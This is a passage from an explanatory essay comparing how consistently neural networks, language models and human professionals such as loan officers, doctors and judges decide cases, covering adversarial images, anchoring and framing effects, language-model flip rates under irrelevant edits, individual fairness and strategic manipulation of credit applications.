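Here f₁(A | x) is the probability one network assigns to category A for picture x, and f₂(B | x) is the probability the other assigns to category B. The sum is small only if both networks assign probabilities near 1 to their respective categories, such as lion for one and garbage truck for the other. The search used only the networks' outputs, so a hidden gradient could not have sent it in the wrong direction.

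The researchers ran the search at least eight times for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered category pairs. They kept the three most controversial pictures from each combination, 1,008 in all. Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, choosing between the two networks' labels with no time limit, so every picture had ten judgments.

Each network matched people's choices about half the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B/16. The majority choice of the other viewers matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks agreed with people no more often on pictures that all ten people had labelled the same way.

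The design partly explains this result. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the four figures had to average about 50%. But the design did not require each figure to be close to 50%. In the researchers' simulations, if people's choices had followed one of the networks, with a realistic amount of human disagreement, that network would have scored about 86% and the others less. None of the four stood out in this way.

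The scores on pictures aimed at other networks are better evidence of a general gap, because nothing forced them towards 50%. On those pictures, the four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen more robust networks, which weren't used to make any of the pictures, averaged 67.3%. Two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. The networks that best resisted attacks matched people no more closely than the rest.

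These percentages don't measure how often a network and a person would disagree about an ordinary photograph. Suppose two banks' models process the same 1,000 loan applications and disagree on 20. Loan officers agree with both models on the other 980, and side with each model on 10 of the disputed ones. Each model then matches the officers on 99% of all applications but only 50% of the disputed ones. Reznik and colleagues selected for disagreement much more heavily than this, using artificial pictures and a choice of only two labels. Their experiment shows that robust networks and people draw the line between categories in different places, but not how often everyday cases fall between those lines.

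It also leaves human stability largely untested, because the search targeted particular networks and nobody ran one against a particular person. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because targeting one viewer is so difficult.

### Anchors, wording and order

Loan officers seldom judge altered pixels, so a closer test for them is an application that changes only in an irrelevant detail. A bank could give half its officers Ana's original application and the other half the same application with a crossed-out request for $15,000. If the second group approved amounts closer to $15,000, the crossed-out figure would have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls judgments towards itself.

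Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, tested whether a dice roll could change the sentences that German legal professionals gave. The participants read about a shoplifting case and rolled dice that were loaded to total either 3 or 9. They first considered whether the sentence in months should be above or below the total, then gave a sentence. Those who rolled a 9 gave nearly 8 months on average, compared with just over 5 for those who rolled a 3. They had seen the number come from dice, so they had no reason to think it was relevant to the crime.

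Changing the wording can have a similar effect. McNeil and co-authors (1982) described two treatments for lung cancer to doctors. Some read that 90% of patients survive the first month after surgery, and others read that 10% die in that month. The two statements are equivalent, but about 84% of the doctors who saw the survival figures chose surgery, compared with about 50% of those who saw the mortality figures.

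Each doctor saw only one version, so the study can't identify who would have switched. It does put limits on how many. If a share a chooses surgery under one wording and a share b under the other,

smallest possible flip rate = |a − b|

largest possible flip rate = min(a, 1 − b) + min(1 − a, b)

Leaving aside sampling error, between 34% and 66% of the doctors would have changed their answer if the wording had changed. This is a serious failure of local stability, because the change in wording alters no fact about the patient.

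Order also affects people's decisions. Bergus and co-authors (1998) found that family doctors gave different estimates of the chance of a urinary infection when they read the same findings in a different order. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that loan officers in India whose pay did not depend on accuracy were about 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved the previous one. The effect was weaker when pay did depend on accuracy. The loan study shows a failure of repeatability, because the same file could get a different decision depending on the one before it.

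Some of these findings are better supported than others. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated classic experiments in 36 groups of participants. Anchoring was at least as strong as in the originals, and the effect of wording was weaker but clear. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers, so the evidence on professionals still comes from smaller studies. A follow-up project in 2018 found practically no effect from a number that people just happened to see, such as the "97" in the name of a phone. Anchors seem to work mainly when people have to compare their answer with them.

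The most famous result about judges is among the weakest. Danziger and co-authors (2011) reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break. Critics pointed out that the order of cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last, so the pattern could arise even if hunger and fatigue had no effect.

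### Why a fair comparison is hard

If a credit model's score is smooth, an attacker without access to its weights can estimate the effect of a small change in each of 28 numeric fields in only 29 runs, by changing one field at a time. Each run starts from the same state.

A loan officer's answers vary even when the file does not. Suppose an officer rates risk from 0 to 100, and ratings of the same file vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A change in one field raises the average rating by 1 point. If the officer rates each version n times, the uncertainty in the difference is

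standard error = 10 · √(2/n)

To bring this down to half a point, barely enough to detect the change, the officer would have to make 800 fresh judgments of each version. But the officer would remember Ana's file by the second reading, and no experimenter can erase that memory. Using 1,600 different officers avoids the memory problem, but then the result describes the group and not any one officer's decision boundary.

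Robust accuracy under a white-box attack therefore has no human equivalent. When a network scores 0% and people hardly react, the attacker's knowledge of the network explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the experiment with pairs of pictures, the images were made with models other than the network being tested, yet that network followed the alteration on 85.3% of trials, compared with only 52% for people. Even that test favoured people somewhat, because one network resembles another more than it resembles a brain.

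The studies of professionals tilt the comparison the other way, against people, because psychologists chose dice rolls and mortality figures that they expected to influence them. A credit model that has no input for a crossed-out request or the previous applicant's result will ignore both, just as a loan officer will ignore a change of one pixel level in a scanned form. A bank could run a fairer test by choosing the irrelevant changes in advance, without regard to either side's known weaknesses, and giving its officers and its model the same pairs of files. That would compare how they handle ordinary variation, but it wouldn't show the worst case for the officers.

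## Are language models more consistent judges than people?

A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read a whole loan application, including a crossed-out request that a credit model has no field for. The details that sway a loan officer can therefore sway the language model too. Researchers can give models and people the same files, which makes the comparison fairer.

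### Why the same question can get two answers

A frozen classifier gets repeatability almost for free, but a language model may not. It writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a score zᵢ for each possible next token and usually picks one at random, with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives Ana's file the one-word answer "approve" 70% of the time and "refuse" 30% of the time. Two runs then agree 58% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the chance of "approve" to 98.6%, so two runs agree about 97% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

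Even fixed settings don't guarantee that a model will repeat its answer. Rounding can vary with the chip and with the other requests in the batch, as it did in Zhang and Chu's tests. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites experiments by Atil and co-authors in which hosted models gave varying answers under fixed settings.

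Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decide whether a bank should respond to consumer complaints with a payment, a correction or nothing. At a temperature of zero, 2.8% of its decisions differed from those it had made on identical texts on an earlier day. Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text, changed its most probable answer on 2.5% of texts when Priest scored them twice. Both rates are more than a hundred times the one in 5,000 that Zhang and Chu measured between chips.

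Lee and Park tested whether 26 models would reverse a decision when given their own previous answer as context, using Korean-language decision problems for students. Among the newer models the reversal rate was 38.5%, and individual models ranged from about 1% to 85%. The rate fell to 6.9% when the model first had to sort the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals. Lee and Park claim only that this step made the decisions steadier, not that it improved them.

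A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or the customer noticing. A bank that submits the same file in March and September may then get answers from two different models. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of retraining stability, but Ana could not tell it from a failure of repeatability.

Carissa Chen, a law and economics student, tested whether language models interpret legal texts consistently. According to Harvard Law School's account of a panel on her work, she put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that a model's answer to the same question could change within months. Irrelevant context also affected answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable.

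Chen argues that a person would probably give the same answer about the tomato six months later. That is plausible for tomatoes, but courts mostly have to interpret words on which ordinary readers might differ. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge on the panel, had consulted ChatGPT about whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The panel's moderator, Lawrence Lessig, asked whether the instability comes from language models themselves or from the way companies sell them. Part of it must come from the way they are sold, because a court that ran its own frozen copy would have no silent updates, though it would still have the problem with the colour red.

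### Two experiments with federal judges

The most widely reported comparisons with human judges suggest the opposite. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The four versions of the appeal differed in whether the description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

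Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked. The judges' result is less certain than the model's because there were only 31 judges, or about eight for each of the four versions.

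In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. GPT-5 and the judges had to decide, as a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota, whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to follow a fixed rule or a more flexible standard.

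GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, according to press accounts. If that share was the same in every version of the case, two judges who read the same version would agree about half the time.

This is strong evidence about how much decisions would vary if one model replaced many judges. But it compares one model, run many times, with 61 different people, so it can't show how often any one judge would have changed their own answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, according to passages from the paper quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, so at least two models agreed. The same passages imply that some other language models departed from the law.

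The experiment is also a narrow test of local stability, because sympathy was the only factor it varied that was supposed to make no difference. The place of the accident and the governing doctrine can change the correct answer, so a good judge has to respond to them. Posner and Saran did not vary the parties' names, the order of the facts or the style of the writing. Commenters on Hacker News also objected that federal judges usually leave technical questions like this one to their clerks, and that GPT-5 may have seen the original study of the judges during training.

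Posner and Saran follow the original study in calling any departure from the law an "error", but they add that such a departure may be legitimate. A flexible standard gives judges discretion to reach a different result from the one a surface reading suggests. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, as one would expect if they were using this discretion, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also made errors under the rule, where discretion is a weaker justification.

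The war crimes paper, as quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025), argues that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. The paper adds that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students should conclude that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals. That conclusion depends on whether professionals do judge better. Experience could teach them when to depart from a rule, but it could also teach them that nobody will stop them from doing so.

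Posner returned to the question in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that in a case that could go either way, he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

### Swapping names, credentials and phrases

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested more of the details that Posner and Saran held fixed. They gave 11 language models pairs of short cases from ten fields. The two cases in a pair differed in a person's name or background, in the credentials of a source, or in the wording of the same fact, such as "95% survived" and "5% died".

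Overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3% and GPT-5.2 at 3.7%. Flip rates varied more by field than by model. The table gives flip rates in percent for five of the fields, averaged over the 11 models.

| Decision | Name swapped | Credentials swapped | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | 4.7 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| Hiring | 2.7 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
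| Health care priority | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Loan approval | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Criminal sentencing | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Average of all ten fields | 2.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The 22.6% for investment advice doesn't clearly measure a fault. In one pair, the company's revenue, margins and growth stay the same, but its "strong buy" rating comes from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst for the sector in the first version and from a retail investor's blog in the second. A good analyst's opinion is some evidence about a share, so a sensible adviser might recommend buying in the first case and holding in the second. The 20.4% for wording is harder to excuse, provided the two phrasings are equivalent. Both figures come from only about ten pairs per model, and the paper gives a range of 16% to 32% for the 22.6%. If every model saw the same ten pairs, the true uncertainty is larger.

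Basu and Chakraborty also estimated how often trivial edits flip a decision. They changed only the punctuation or a single word, such as "significant" to "substantial", in 300 control pairs and got a flip rate of about 5%. But five of the 11 models had total flip rates below 5%. Swapping a defendant's name is unlikely to flip fewer decisions than moving a comma, so one baseline can't fit all the models, and each needs its own. Without separate baselines, the average flip rate of 5.8% for credentials is weak evidence that the credentials themselves caused the flips, though the rates in investment advice are too high for the baseline to explain.

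Decisions may be less stable on real cases than on invented ones. Basu and Chakraborty built 300 more pairs from the charges, ages and prior offences in the COMPAS records, and GPT-5.2's decision flipped in 10.0% of them. Swapping only names or race flipped it in 7.5%.

These rates still look low compared with what we know about people. At least 34% of the doctors in the lung cancer study would have changed their answer if the question had been worded differently, while the models changed 3.8% of their health care decisions. But the two figures come from different cases. The doctors faced a close choice between two treatments, and a small influence changes a close choice much more easily than a clear one.

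### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest's main experiment used changes that complainants make without meaning to. He took 1,000 real complaints to the US consumer finance regulator and had two language models rewrite each in 36 styles, such as that of an older, college-educated person from a rural area. He told the models to keep every fact. He then compared which versions would have got the complainant money.

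| Model deciding | Two versions get different monetary decisions | Complaints on which the 36 versions disagree | Effect of facts ÷ largest average effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% | 387 |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 75 |

The percentages in the first column are low because the models rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it for 8.6% of versions. If 3.8% of pairs disagree, then in half of those, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version gets money and the second doesn't. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 gives 22%, so someone whose complaint won a payment would have had roughly a one in five chance of losing it by writing in another of the 36 styles. For GPT-5-mini the chance is about 28%.

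The high ratios in the last column are compatible with this because they compare averages, in which opposite shifts can cancel. If a formal style wins money for one complainant and loses it for another, both decisions flip but the average effect of formality is zero. To get the ratios, Priest had GPT-4o-mini write two altered versions of each of 200 complaints. One added a documented bank error and a dollar loss, and the other recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. The gap between these two versions was 49 to 387 times the largest average gap between styles. GPT-5-mini has the highest ratio and also the most flips.

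The average gaps were indeed tiny. Older, college-educated and wealthier styles got slightly more generous treatment, but on these complaints no gap in the rate of payment exceeded half a percentage point. Jev's probabilities show why the flips have so little to do with whom the writer sounds like. Priest measured how far the probabilities moved between two texts, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change:

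| Comparison | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| Same text, answer options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two rewrites in the same style | 0.091 |
| Two rewrites in different styles | 0.092 |

Rewording a complaint moved the answer, and it hardly mattered whether the new wording suggested a different kind of person.

Altered facts in the rewrites explain little of the instability, unless both of the other language models used to check for them missed a lot. These models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of rewrites, though they seldom flagged the same ones. When Priest left out every flagged rewrite, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate was still 94% of what it had been.

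Some of the flips must be failures of repeatability, since GPT-4o-mini also changed a few decisions on identical texts. The experiment didn't test human complaint handlers on the 36 versions, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent.

### When the incriminating evidence comes last

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compares people's and models' judgments of the same cases. It uses simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. In each trial, a person or model read the two passages in either order and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In half the trials, they also gave a rating after the first passage. The human data came from an earlier study of about 120 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each completed 720 trials.

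All three gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. The table shows the differences, in points, between the reported averages.

| Decider | One rating at the end | With an extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, while the order effect in GPT-5.2 was about a third the size of the effect in people. The halfway rating also raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, which did not happen with people.

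The newer model was therefore more stable than people in this test, but not fully stable. Its advantage was larger in how closely ratings of the same case agreed. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the typical spread of ratings for one case, in the same order and procedure, was about 0.6 points for GPT-5.2, 1 point for GPT-4o, and between 2.5 and 3 points for people. As in the experiment with GPT-5 and the federal judges, this compares repeated runs of one model with ratings from many different people. Differences between people still matter to a defendant, who has no say in which person hears the case.

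Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but didn't reliably change GPT-5.2's. Telling the models to act as a legal expert didn't reliably reduce the effect in either model. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating made the effect 0.39 points larger. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 left the pattern almost unchanged, because a lower temperature reduces random variation and the order effect isn't random.

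### What makes a language model steadier?

Taking the final decision away from the model has worked better than changing its instructions. In Basu and Chakraborty's version, the language model only fills in a short form, and a fixed rubric turns the form into a decision. Their loan rubric gives 2 points for good credit, 1 for stable employment and 1 for low debt, and approves anyone with at least 2 points. This rubric resembles the reasoned rule that Kahneman and colleagues recommended for human lenders.

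Flip rates fell for seven of the nine models tested this way. Kimi-K2.5's rate fell from 5.5% to zero and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 5.3% to 0.2%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate stayed at 1.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%.

Basu and Chakraborty suspect that GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently. Under the loan rubric, this could happen with an applicant who has fair credit, a stable job and debts on the border between "low" and "medium". The rubric approves the loan if the model labels the debts "low" and refuses it if the model labels them "medium", so a new phrasing could reverse the decision by changing that one label. A model that read the whole file might have given the debts less weight.

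The effect also depended on the field. The rubric cut the flip rate for swapped credentials from 10.9% to zero in hiring and from 22.6% to 10.3% in investment advice. In university admissions, models almost never flipped without a rubric, but with one they flipped on 12.2% of credential swaps and 16.3% of wording changes. The tests with and without rubrics used somewhat different cases and models, but the difference is large enough to justify testing a rubric before relying on it.

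A low flip rate is useful only if decisions still respond to the facts. Priest checked this for his own remedy, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. Decisions stayed about as sensitive to the facts. The rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels by 94% and its gap between rich and poor styles by 87%, but it reversed Jev's gaps for age and education.

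Rewriting complaints in a standard style did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. The rewrite is itself a new wording, which can change the decision on a borderline complaint just as the original wording could. Priest also had each complaint decided in three standard styles and took a majority vote. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of version pairs with different monetary decisions fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop small enough to be chance, and the vote took three times as much computation.

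## When does a flipped decision count as an inconsistent one?

When a model gave one complaint different decisions in different styles, Priest called the difference arbitrary. He defines arbitrariness as instability under "changes that should not matter". Few people would object when the facts of a complaint stay the same and only the wording changes. It is harder to say what should matter when a loan application shows $100 less income, and the argument from fragility to inconsistency depends on the answer. That argument has four premises:

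1. A small change to a case can flip the model's decision.
2. The change should have made no difference.
3. Such changes happen in practice, by accident or because someone makes them.
4. People who judge the same cases flip less often.

If all four premises are true, the model has less local stability than people do, though it may still be more repeatable. The first premise holds for nearly every undefended model that researchers have attacked. The second and third need more argument than they usually get. The fourth is an empirical question, and some of the experiments with people and language models supported it while others contradicted it.

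### Every yes-or-no rule has an edge

Some flips are unavoidable. Take an application that a bank approves and one that it refuses, and turn the first into the second a few dollars at a time. The decision has to change at some step, and the applications on either side of that step are almost identical. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a model F locally robust at a point x if

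‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′)

They note that no model can meet this condition at every point unless it is "entirely degenerate", such as one that gives everyone the same answer. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that proving robustness at chosen points does not establish it at all points.

Rules that people apply also have cutoffs. A lender who refuses the bottom 30% of applicants will treat two people just on either side of that line differently. A loan officer with no written rule still has to say yes or no, so also has a cutoff, though it may move from day to day. Sorting incomes into bands doesn't remove the problem, because a single dollar can move someone into the next band.

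So a flip alone is not enough to show inconsistency. It is evidence of inconsistency if the change was irrelevant, such as a different order of columns, or if the score moved out of proportion to the change. Ana's $100 moved her score only from 0.7503 to 0.7495. The model scored the two versions of her file almost identically, and the decision flipped because the bank's cut-off fell between the two scores. If the same $100 had taken her score from 0.95 to 0.40, the model would be inconsistent wherever the bank put its cut-off.

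Undefended image classifiers fail this second test, since a faint change to an image can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Their decision boundaries also pass too close to real photographs. Few real photographs are halfway between a cat and a truck, so a good classifier could keep its boundary in the empty space between them. In lending, applicants' ability to repay varies continuously, so some applicants will be close to any cut-off. The cut-off objection is therefore a valid excuse for many flips in lending but for very few in image classification.

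A bank can soften the edge by adding a third answer, "refer to a person". Leino and colleagues define a model as globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other get different answers, unless at least one of them gets this third answer. For a single score s(x) with cut-off t, it is enough to refer every application with

|s(x) − t| ≤ K·ε

where K is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. At Ana's bank, z (the weighted sum behind her score) changes by 0.04 for every $1,000 of income. To tolerate income errors of up to $500, the bank would refer everyone whose z is within 0.02 of the cut-off. Ana's is within 0.0014, so a loan officer would see her file.

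After that, an error of $500 can't turn an approval directly into a refusal. But the bank now has two cutoffs, one between approval and review and one between review and refusal, and the officer who reviews Ana's file still has to choose between approval and refusal.

### A limit on how fast decisions may change

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put the idea of proportion into a formula. Their principle, individual fairness, is that similar people should get similar treatment:

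D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets. For two people applying for a yes-or-no loan, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If Ana and another applicant, Dan, are 0.05 apart, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points.

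The lender draws lots under this scheme. An ordinary cut-off gives everyone a chance of approval of either 0 or 1, which breaks the bound for similar people on opposite sides of it. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) consider a looser bound that lets two people's chances differ by up to α·d(x, y) + β, where d(x, y) is the distance between their applications and α and β are constants. They prove that if applications can vary continuously, any fixed rule that approves some people and refuses others breaks even this bound, however large α is, unless β is at least 1, which would permit any difference at all.

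Decisions made by lottery aren't repeatable, because the same file can win one draw and lose the next. Applicants can also improve their odds by reapplying. Someone with a 10% chance on each try has an 88% chance of at least one approval in 20 tries. Wu, Chen and Liu give both problems as reasons to turn the lottery back into a fixed rule.

How often similar applicants get different answers depends on how the bank runs the lottery. Suppose the lottery gives Ana a 52% chance and Dan a 50% chance. The bank could draw one number between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose chance is at least that high. Ana and Dan then get different answers only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.52, which is 2% of the time. No other method preserves individual fairness better, but the total number of approvals depends heavily on one draw. If the bank draws a separate number for each applicant, the total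 is steadier, but Ana and Dan get different answers half the time. Wu, Chen and Liu propose a compromise in which similar applicants usually share a number, which keeps the total close to the lottery's and raises α by at most one half.

Whichever method the bank uses, the finished rule again has a decision boundary. The random draw makes the rule fair because nobody knew beforehand where the boundary would fall.

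### Similar for what purpose?

Individual fairness and local stability both limit how far the output may move when the input moves a little. *fAux* (2022), which presents a fairness test, calls the two criteria nearly identical in form. It distinguishes them by purpose, with robustness tests used to find weakness against abnormal inputs and fairness tests used to find sensitivity to protected attributes such as race.

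Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) point out in *Individual Fairness Revisited* that a certified radius can vary from one input to the next, whereas the fairness bound is the same for everyone. They make networks individually fair with randomised smoothing, which is also used to certify image classifiers, but their networks output each answer's share of the votes instead of the winning answer. On four real data sets, the networks they smoothed with Gaussian noise were often about as accurate as the originals. If a bank then approved every applicant with a majority of the votes, two nearly identical applicants could again get different decisions.

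Robustness researchers can choose a pixel distance for convenience, but a distance between people determines who deserves the same treatment. Dwork and colleagues call justifying that distance one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want it to be public, and imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They mention credit scores as an existing example, but say these more naturally measure quality than similarity.

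The test can also be circular. A bank that measured similarity by its own model's scores would pass automatically, because, as Yeom and Fredrikson prove, every model is individually fair under the distance that its own outputs define. Even the bank that approves only even-numbered incomes would pass if it counted $50,000 and $50,001 as completely different.

Their solution is to consider only simple distances that give each field a fixed weight. Among these they look for the tightest one that a given model satisfies, meaning that no smaller distance of this kind would still hold for the model, and then ask whether it is reasonable. For a linear score, it is the sum of the differences in each field, weighted by the size of the coefficients. For z at Ana's bank, with amounts in thousands of dollars, this is

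d(x, y) = 0.04 · |difference in income| + 0.10 · |difference in amount requested|

An extra $1,000 of borrowing therefore counts as much as $2,500 of income. A regulator could probably judge that ratio more easily than come up with one.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, look for people who are treated differently from similar people by comparing each person's score with a weighted average over that group. Suppose Ana scored 0.40 and three nearly identical applicants scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. With equal weights, and counting Ana herself, the average would be 0.70, so her score would be 0.30 below it. This difference depends on the comparison group, so it can change even if Ana's score does not. An applicant with nobody similar in the data is compared only with herself and the difference is zero, so the most unusual people appear perfectly consistent.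 Zhao and Ng therefore report, alongside the results, how many people have anyone else to be compared with.

None of these methods can establish that a change should not matter. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about sentencing. Sentences should vary with the crime and not with the defendant's race, but whether they should vary with many other factors depends on values. The second premise therefore needs a separate defence for each kind of change.

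### Advice, lies and real improvement

The arithmetic of an attack can also produce useful advice. A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what small change would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), look for an altered application x′ that makes this sum small:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

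Here y′ is the output the applicant wants, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching it relative to staying close to the original. This is nearly the sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised to make a network mislabel a picture. A bank could use the results of one program either as attacks or in letters to customers.

Ben, whose estimated risk was just above his bank's limit, would learn from such a letter that he needed $66 less in monthly debt payments. He could pay off a loan or leave it off the form, and the model would receive the same numbers and approve him either way. The approval would probably be right if he had paid off the loan, because his finances would have changed, but wrong if he had left it off the form, because his risk would be the same as before.

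The decision is wrong but not inconsistent, because someone who really owed $66 less should get a better answer. A loan officer who believed the form would make the same mistake. Many attacks on credit models change fields that ought to matter, such as income, so the second premise fails for them. Their success shows that the lender needs to check what applicants write. An altered photograph is different, because it still contains everything a viewer needs to recognise the cat. A credit model would show a comparable fault if, for example, it approved Ben after he claimed slightly more debt and changed nothing else.

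Strategic classification is the study of how people change their data in response to a decision rule. In the basic model, an applicant makes a change if it is worth more than it costs:

v · [p(x′) − p(x)] > cost of changing x to x′

Here v is the value of the loan to the applicant and p is the chance of approval. Suppose the loan is worth $1,000 to Ben, and understating his debt-to-income ratio costs him $150 per point, counting the risk of getting caught. With a hard cut-off he needs 1.6 points, so lying costs him $240 and gains him $1,000. With a lottery in which each point raised his chance by at most 10 percentage points, a point would be worth at most $100 to him, so no lie of any size would pay. A rule that satisfies individual fairness can protect against manipulation in this way, which Wu, Chen and Liu describe as a significant benefit.

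The lottery also cuts the reward for paying off the loan to $100 a point. The model receives only the numbers, so it cannot discourage lies about a field without also discouraging real improvement in it. Verification can, because it raises the cost of lying without changing the cost of repaying a debt.

Some honest changes don't make repayment more likely either. Ben could move a debt into his wife's name, which would lower his ratio without improving the household's finances. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) distinguish such gaming from improvement and prove that anyone designing a rule to encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem. A lender must know which fields influence repayment and which are only correlated with it, and accuracy on past loans does not reveal that.

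### Do rare inputs matter?

The third premise looks weak for models that nobody has a reason to attack. An ordinary image classifier can fail on every attacked picture and still keep nearly all its correct answers under faint random noise. If inconsistency means the share of real decisions that come out differently for no good reason, a flaw that ordinary inputs almost never trigger adds very little to it.

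The usual reply is that applicants want the loan, so the changes they make aren't random. Niewzwaag and colleagues argue that digital application systems give applicants more ways to manipulate the input. The risk is greatest where applicants report their own figures and the lender does little to check them. Since someone may then be looking for a harmful input, how often one would occur by chance is the wrong measure.

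Applicants who want to flip a decision may not be able to, since most see only one decision and do not know the model's weights. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked a bank's overdraft system with far more knowledge than a customer has, and found valid flips for 8.45% of the real overdrafts. If one customer in 50 tried and succeeded as often as that attack, about 0.17% of decisions would flip.

That estimate could rise quickly if applicants shared what they learned. A broker who handles many applications sees many decisions, and learns even more from counterfactual letters because each one gives a point on the decision boundary. At Ana's bank the boundary is a straight line, so two different letters are enough to draw it. For a linear score with 20 numeric fields, 20 suitably different letters would be enough. Mapping a deep network's boundary would take many more, but a broker needs to know only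 the part near the clients' applications.

So the premise is plausible for a lender that relies on unverified statements and gives detailed reasons for refusals. It is much less plausible for a lender that checks income and debts independently, though accidental errors can still flip some of its decisions.

### When one model decides for everyone

A flip rate doesn't measure how errors are distributed among applicants. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 20% of applicants like Carla. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and cut-off, the chance is 20%, even though the average error rate is the same.

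Priest cites Creel and Hellman for the view that arbitrariness at scale matters morally in its own right. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they argue that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone by itself. They worry that one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, can shut the same person out of a broad range of opportunities. On this view, agreement between deciders can do harm. People praise models for being perfectly repeatable, but that also means Carla gains nothing by applying again.

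Attackers also benefit when many banks use the same model. A change to an application that flips the model's decision at one bank works at all of them, whereas a false statement that fools one loan officer may fail with the next.

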